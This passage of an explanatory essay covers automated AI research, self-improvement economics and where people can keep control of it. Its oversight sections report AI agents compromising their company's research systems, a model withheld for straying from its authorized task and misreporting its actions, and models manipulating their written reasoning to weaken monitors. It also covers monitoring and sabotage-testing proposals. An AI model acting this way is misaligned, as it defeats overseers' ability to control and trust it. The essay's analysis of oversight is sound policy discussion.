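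AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on, saving 1% of the computing. This is self-application, but the saving hardly compounds. If Google used the saved computing to run more searches, and they were as productive as the first, the next gain would be about 1% of 1%. A more capable Gemini model would help much more than one that is cheaper to train, because it could propose changes that the old model would never have tried.

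A compiler that compiles itself reaches a fixed point because its source stays the same. AlphaEvolve changes the source and measures how long each version takes to run on a real processor, which provides information that was not in the program. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), these running times were AlphaEvolve's only information about the hardware. A machinist gets new information in much the same way when he compares his plate with another. The search can therefore find improvements that a compiler misses. In another test, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine, by up to 32.5%, working on low-level instructions that compilers had already optimized heavily.

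A search like this can still get stuck, as EURISKO did, if none of the model's proposals scores better. It also needs a score that measures what people want, and defining one can still be hard even though generating candidates has become easy. Google DeepMind's team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and set up most of them within hours. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in about a fifth of them. Other problems took far longer to set up. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

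By May 2026, AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in the design of Google's TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the chipmaking company Substrate used the tool to make its lithography calculations several times faster. Software improvements therefore now feed into chip technology, though a factory still has to make the chips.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AlphaEvolve could test its routine with little computing power. Testing a new training method may require training a model with it, which ties up processors that researchers could use for something else. If AI systems produced a hundred times as many ideas and the number of processors stayed the same, most of the ideas might have to wait to be tested.

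Whether they would depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using about 20% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they don't change the mix, it is zero. When the elasticity is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computing. When it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much thinking is added, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, which has an elasticity of 0.5.

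*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first estimate was 2.58. The second replaced the amount of computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and came to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the paper's model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

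These results imply very different amounts of research. If thinking and computing start with equal weight, and AI multiplies the thinking by 100 while computing stays fixed, the amount of research grows to about 35 times its earlier level with an elasticity of 2.58 but doesn't grow at all with an elasticity of zero.

Both estimates come from the same 27 yearly observations, and they conflict because they use different prices. Computing got much cheaper compared with wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. That suggests they were using computing in place of people. But the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. If a unit of computing costs half as much and a full-size experiment needs ten times as many units, the experiment costs five times as much. If companies spend a growing share of their money on experiments as experiments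 get more expensive, they probably can't do without them.

Which version is right therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If AI systems got better at predicting a large model's behaviour from a small one, they could run more useful experiments on the same hardware, and more progress would be possible even under the second estimate.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

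An elasticity of 1 is the middle case. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses this value and gives computing two-thirds of the weight, so doubling the thinking alone counts as only a third of a doubling in research effort. This cuts the estimated return on software research about threefold, to below 1. One experiment the paper proposes, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, would provide far better evidence than wages and headcounts.

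Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks at another use of processors, which is to run AI researchers. In his model, progress accelerates only if AI systems quickly become both more capable and more efficient. If they only become more capable, they take over more tasks, but a fixed number of processors has to be divided among those tasks. If they only become more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress.

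Capability seems to be improving fast enough in this model, but efficiency is on the borderline. Tadepalli estimates that AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. At those rates, doubling the research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress would slow down if that figure were below 2. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and progress accelerated in 49% of them, though he stresses that this is not a probability. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so it can't be used to answer the objection that Whitfill and Wu were testing. Including a shortage of experiments would presumably lower the 49%.

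About a year after Whitfill's paper with Wu, he and eight other economists went through the possible bottlenecks again, including data, experiments, and computing for training and running models. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and his co-author Tom Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair, because the sceptics have a plausible mechanism but no good measurement of its strength.

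### How much of a gain reaches the next model?

An AI system can have a good idea that never makes it into a later model, because the code fails review, nobody has the processors to test it, or another team doesn't hear about it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls the share of the potential gain that gets through "operational closure". With one letter changed, his condition for a self-amplifying loop is

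R = χ × a / h > 1

Here χ is operational closure, the share of the potential gain that is realized, between 0 and 1. The gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if χ were 1, and h is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. Suppose a is 3% and h is 2%. If χ is 0.5, R is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, and the effect fades from one round to the next. If χ is 0.8, R is 1.2 and the effect grows.

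Operational closure is different from unattended operation. A company can have high operational closure with many people in the loop, as long as they evaluate and adopt the AI systems' work efficiently. A fully automatic laboratory has low closure if most of its results are wrong. A company might therefore cross the threshold by reviewing its agents' work better, without giving them more independence.

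By this measure, compilers have almost perfect closure (χ), since all of the extra speed reaches the next version, but their a is close to zero. In AI research, a is probably larger and χ smaller. Anthropic's employees, for instance, already produce more ideas than the company can pursue.

Nobody has measured these quantities yet. Burtsev assumes that closure is 0.5 today and rises as AI becomes more capable, and he chose his values of a to produce different scenarios. He also warns that fast progress is poor evidence that R is above 1, because more spending can speed up research without changing R. A loop that has just crossed the threshold can look like ordinary progress for a while. If companies learn from each other, the whole field can be self-amplifying even when no single company is.

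Burtsev also shows that a small lead can't grow faster than ln(R) / τ, however much research a company does. Here τ is the length of a round, meaning the time before an improvement in AI speeds up later research. With R at 1.2 and τ at six months, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. With τ at one month, it could double in about four months.

A related result in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is that modelled AI capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least three months, at most four fit in a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be extremely fast. If the four rounds multiplied some measure of capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would rise about a thousandfold in a year. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to slow into an S-curve well before infinity,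 as usually happens in finite systems, but they say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

### Is research taste a lasting advantage?

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, so the dispute about computing is partly about research taste. Taste also matters because more copies of a system may not make up for poor judgment. Tadepalli thinks it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

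Anthropic says that models may be unable to get a great researcher's judgment from more data and computing power. But it also points out that models used to be bad at explaining jokes and working out what other people believe, and then they learned. It adds that major new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

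The older loops offer some support for the view that models will acquire research taste late. Programmers in the early 1950s were sure that efficient programming needed human ingenuity, and FORTRAN proved them wrong within a few years. However, IBM's team could run a compiled program to see how fast it was. A choice of research direction may not show results for a year, so a model has much less to learn from.

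Researchers can judge smaller choices sooner. A researcher who decides what to try next on a crashing training run knows within hours whether it helped, and Claude improved at decisions like this between late 2025 and April 2026. This part of research taste seems to be a skill that models learn late. Choosing a year's research will probably take them longer to learn, but there is no good evidence that they can't. Deciding what AI systems should be for is different because the answer depends on what people want.

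Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste, because each researcher could direct far more work. This seems too strong. If choosing directions takes 5% of the time and people keep doing it at the same speed, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to twentyfold. That would be an enormous change, but improvements would not keep making later ones easier.

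### Arguing from four examples

Machine tools, compilers, chip design and chip manufacturing are a small sample. Even if a third of all improvement loops accelerated without needing more people, a random sample of four would include none of them about 20% of the time, or (2/3)⁴.

These four are also a biased sample. They are famous because they kept improving for decades and left good records, while a loop that stopped improving after a year in a workshop would probably be forgotten. Improvement loops may therefore look more successful than they usually are, which would support the sceptics' case. The four are also closely connected, so they provide less evidence than four separate cases would. Compilers run on chips, chip designers rely on software, and chip factories need precisely machined equipment.

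More examples could settle the main disagreement only if machines did some of the thinking in them, and EURISKO is the only earlier case that comes close.

The history is a better guide to individual steps than to the speed of the whole loop. A wafer takes just as many months to manufacture whether a person or an AI system designed the chip, and a search that optimizes the wrong score goes wrong no matter who wrote the score. Estimating how fast the software loop can run between those steps requires measurements of AI research itself. The companies have most of the best measurements, such as how a team's progress changes when its computing budget changes.

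## Where can people keep control of automated AI research?

People can control a step of AI research because the work can't continue without them, or because a rule requires their approval. Until early 2025, people wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code, so an engineer who thought a change was a bad idea could refuse to write it. Nobody had designed this as a safeguard, and it disappeared once Claude could write the code. A rule can keep people in control after the work no longer needs them, but only while somebody enforces it and the people giving approval understand what they are approving.

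*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and use that understanding to control it. By this definition, a manager who can cancel any experiment but can't tell which ones are going wrong has very little oversight.

### Six control points

The table lists six points where a person could stop or redirect automated research, each with the part of an earlier loop it most resembles.

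| Control point | What a person can stop | What the person has to understand | Closest earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of goals | A line of research, before it starts | What the result could do and who would use it | Deciding whether a compiler should compile quickly or produce fast programs |
| Scoring rules and tests | A search that rewards the wrong thing | How an agent could score well without doing the job | Carlini's tests for the C compiler |
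| Review of code and results | A faulty change, before it reaches the next model | What the change does and whether the evidence for it is sound | An operator noticing that a machine has measured a dirty part |
| Computing power | Any experiment too big for its allocation | How much each project uses, and roughly what for | Sending imported parts to a self-copying factory |
| Permission to train further | A large training run, before or during it | Whether tests so far would have revealed dangerous behaviour | Paying for a set of chip masks |
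| Release | Use of the model by customers | What the model can do in the hands of strangers | Copying a chip process to every factory |

People still choose goals, write tests and review results partly because agents are worse at some of this work. As agents improve, people will keep these roles only if companies decide they should. A company could already let software divide up its processors, or release every model that passes an automatic test. But people still control computing power, training and release because they own the processors and answer for what happens, and better AI doesn't change that.

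Choosing the goal gives a person less control when agents choose everything else. Someone who asks for faster training code, for example, leaves most of the method to the agents. Limiting computing power takes much less understanding of the work, because a manager can halve a project's processors without reading any of its code. But the manager may still know nothing about what the agents do with the remaining processors.

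Control over release comes too late for some risks, because companies use new models in their own research first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that recent high-profile incidents involved models that the public could not yet use, so a rule that applied only to public release would have missed them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whatever the company's plans for release.

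Under the same framework, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside experts can advise but have no vote.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised some of its own research systems. On July 20 it shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models the company intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff tested the model's behaviour in smaller runs. Heath (2026) reports in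 *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work.

On August 7, OpenAI imposed a second restriction, allowing Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra, to run only in more secure research environments. Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. In the following week, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

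These figures are enough to estimate the overall effect. Let A be the processors that Astra-class models had before the restriction, and B the processors that other models had. Then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times A. The total fell from about 3.93A to 3.84A, or by roughly 2%.

The restriction kept Astra out of environments that weren't secure enough, as intended. It hardly reduced the computing used for this kind of research, because researchers found other uses for the processors. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with computing power that new controls free up. A government that wanted to slow research would probably have to limit the total computing used for it, since a limit on one model mostly moves the work to other models. However, the 2% figure comes from one week at one company, and experiments on weaker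 models may have taught the researchers less.

OpenAI also now uses automatic monitors to watch training runs and tests in which capable models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A reviewer who is too busy or too confused to reach a conclusion therefore delays the work, rather than letting a dangerous run continue, as would happen under the more usual arrangement where work goes on until somebody objects.

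OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released it anyway, but used its control over the release to require much stronger protections against harmful use, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

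Later that month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra entirely on safety grounds, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it kept to its authorized task and how it reported its actions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

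This is good evidence that a release decision can be more than a formality, because the model was supposed to go into ChatGPT and Codex the next month. But the decision stopped only one version, and by November OpenAI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on chip designs.

### How much can people review?

A company can refuse a model or a change only if somebody notices what is wrong with it. Human code review at Anthropic gives people control because nothing gets through without them, but it is also a bottleneck, so the company has a strong reason to remove it.

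People see only a tiny part of what agents do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's own figures. In August the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents. A system that checks actions before they happen had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority. That may be enough if the system ranks them well. If it mistakes an agent's misbehaviour for something routine, probably nobody will read the transcript.

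Monitoring may also get harder. Many monitors rely on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warning that the company can rely on this reasoning less and less. Advanced models can manipulate what they write, and can now do some complex tasks without writing out their reasoning at all. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasingly important limit on AI progress.

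Some evidence suggests that human review is already getting thinner. Bodkin and colleagues studied proposed code changes at 224 organizations that develop AI software in public. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes where AI had clearly helped.

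If contributors submit 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 0.46 times as many comments, the total number of comments is about 1.3 times what it was. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it suggests reviewers were working at least as hard as before and had far more code to read. They still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024, so a company that counted only approvals would have seen no problem. The code may also have needed fewer comments because it was better, but these data can't show whether it was.

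Review was much rarer for accounts that submit changes in bulk with automatic tools. By the end of the study, people reviewed fewer than 30% of those changes. Researchers at AI companies describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

Automation could also make oversight easier. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave extensive logs of their work, which people usually don't, and that a company can watch agents continuously, something employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code could spend that time checking instead, but the company decides, and it might prefer that they start more projects.

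### Testing the researchers

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to check whether people understand the research they approve. An examiner, preferably from outside the company, chooses a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it. The examiner then interviews the people responsible, perhaps for 90 minutes, giving them too little notice to learn what they should already know. The interviewees can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

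Each important part of the design, code and research process needs at least one person to explain it thoroughly. That person also has to know the results and have analysed them carefully. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because the field understands too little about that.

If the team fails, the company has to stop using or releasing anything that depends on the work until somebody understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases.

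Examiners can learn a lot from a small sample. If a share f of a company's work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen audits is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed it for, but poor at finding a single dangerous experiment. They suggest examiners also look for warning signs, such as large changes that nobody commented on.

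The audits might also help preserve the understanding they test, because people who expect to explain their work have more reason to read it. Bainbridge similarly hoped that regular practice would preserve operators' skills.

No AI company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues want to begin with a pilot that has no power to stop research. Few people are qualified to be examiners, and an examiner who depends on the company for access or income may hesitate to fail anyone. The examiners test understanding rather than judgment, so a researcher could explain a change perfectly and still be wrong to approve it.

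### What outsiders can check

An outsider who wants to check research by an AI system needs more than its code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 published systems that automate some or all of the research process. It found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the seeds (starting values for the system's random choices) or traces (logs of what the system did) needed to reproduce a run.

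Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. They classed nine of the systems as running a closed loop, in which the system uses its results to decide what to do next. Seven of these loops were only mechanical reruns. The developers of the eighth system said it validated its results but offered no outside check. Only the ninth had external validation, because it tested its ideas against physical measurements, and it was built before language-model agents existed.

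The survey covers published systems, so it gives little evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic record internally. They probably keep far more than they release. The gap should also be fairly easy to close, since an agent produces these records as it works and its developers only have to save and share them. A second team could then repeat the research independently, much as people rebuild a compiler independently using a second compiler or a readable seed.

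### Proposed rules

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, produced a statement that AI systems must not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues quote this rule and think people should follow it until somebody can make a strong case that AI research is safe without human oversight.

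Requiring human "assistance" goes further than requiring approval, because it would keep people involved in the work even if the machines no longer needed them. A company where Claude leads a task and a person supervises presumably still meets this standard. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, describes a next stage for companies that adopt AI, in which Claude starts most of the agents and people "monitor by exception". It is less clear whether a company at that stage would meet the standard. Cherny has written that Anthropic is moving towards that stage.

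It is also hard to say what counts as an AI system improving itself. If an agent needed approval for every change to the training code, people would have too many approvals to read most of the changes. Requiring approval only for full training runs would let people consider each decision seriously, but they might miss a harmful change made months earlier. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define an effective limit. One said that more concrete limits have less to do with the danger people are worried about.

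A more modest proposal is to make companies measure and report how far automation has gone. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessors have. Neither company has said what measurements would make it stop.

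Companies' own reports are not enough by themselves. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence. Outside assessments have limits too. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to take its word for what that evidence showed. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some measures confidentially to governments, which would avoid helping competitors.

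The most ambitious proposal is a pause that each participant can verify. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. Scientific American noted that Anthropic gave few specifics about how the pause would work.

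### Competition, cost and empty approval

The most common objection to these rules is competition. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change who is ahead. But competition didn't prevent OpenAI's pause in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, and while both companies were preparing to go public. However, a company willing to pause for two weeks may still refuse to pause for a year.

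Pachocki says the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need smarter models to defend themselves against dangerous AI. But he also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and wants auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the safety rules that companies now set for themselves. Kahn finds these positions somewhat contradictory. They seem compatible if a company can slow its general training and use the freed processors for defensive work. The shift of computing away from Astra shows that researchers can reassign processors within a week, and OpenAI gave safety work priority when it moved projects to its more secure systems.

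Safeguards also add expense and delay. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored, and says its stricter security caused "great cost and delays". Waiting for a person slows some steps much more than others. A week of review makes a three-month training run about 8% longer, while an hour's wait for approval makes an agent's ten-minute experiment take seven times as long. Required approval is therefore most practical for rare and expensive steps, such as large training runs and releases. For the thousands of smaller steps, companies will probably have to rely on automatic monitoring and on people who check a sample.

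Even when people are rarely asked for approval, giving it can become a formality. Bodkin and colleagues point out that when Claude leads a task at Anthropic, the person who approves the output doesn't have to understand it. A low rate of refusals doesn't prove that approval has become a formality, because the work may be good.

Chan and colleagues have proposed a more direct test, in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage some research and checks whether the company's oversight catches the attempt. Companies could test human reviewers in the same way. If a company hid 20 sabotaged experiments in a month's work and its reviewers approved 15, it would know that their approval offered little protection.
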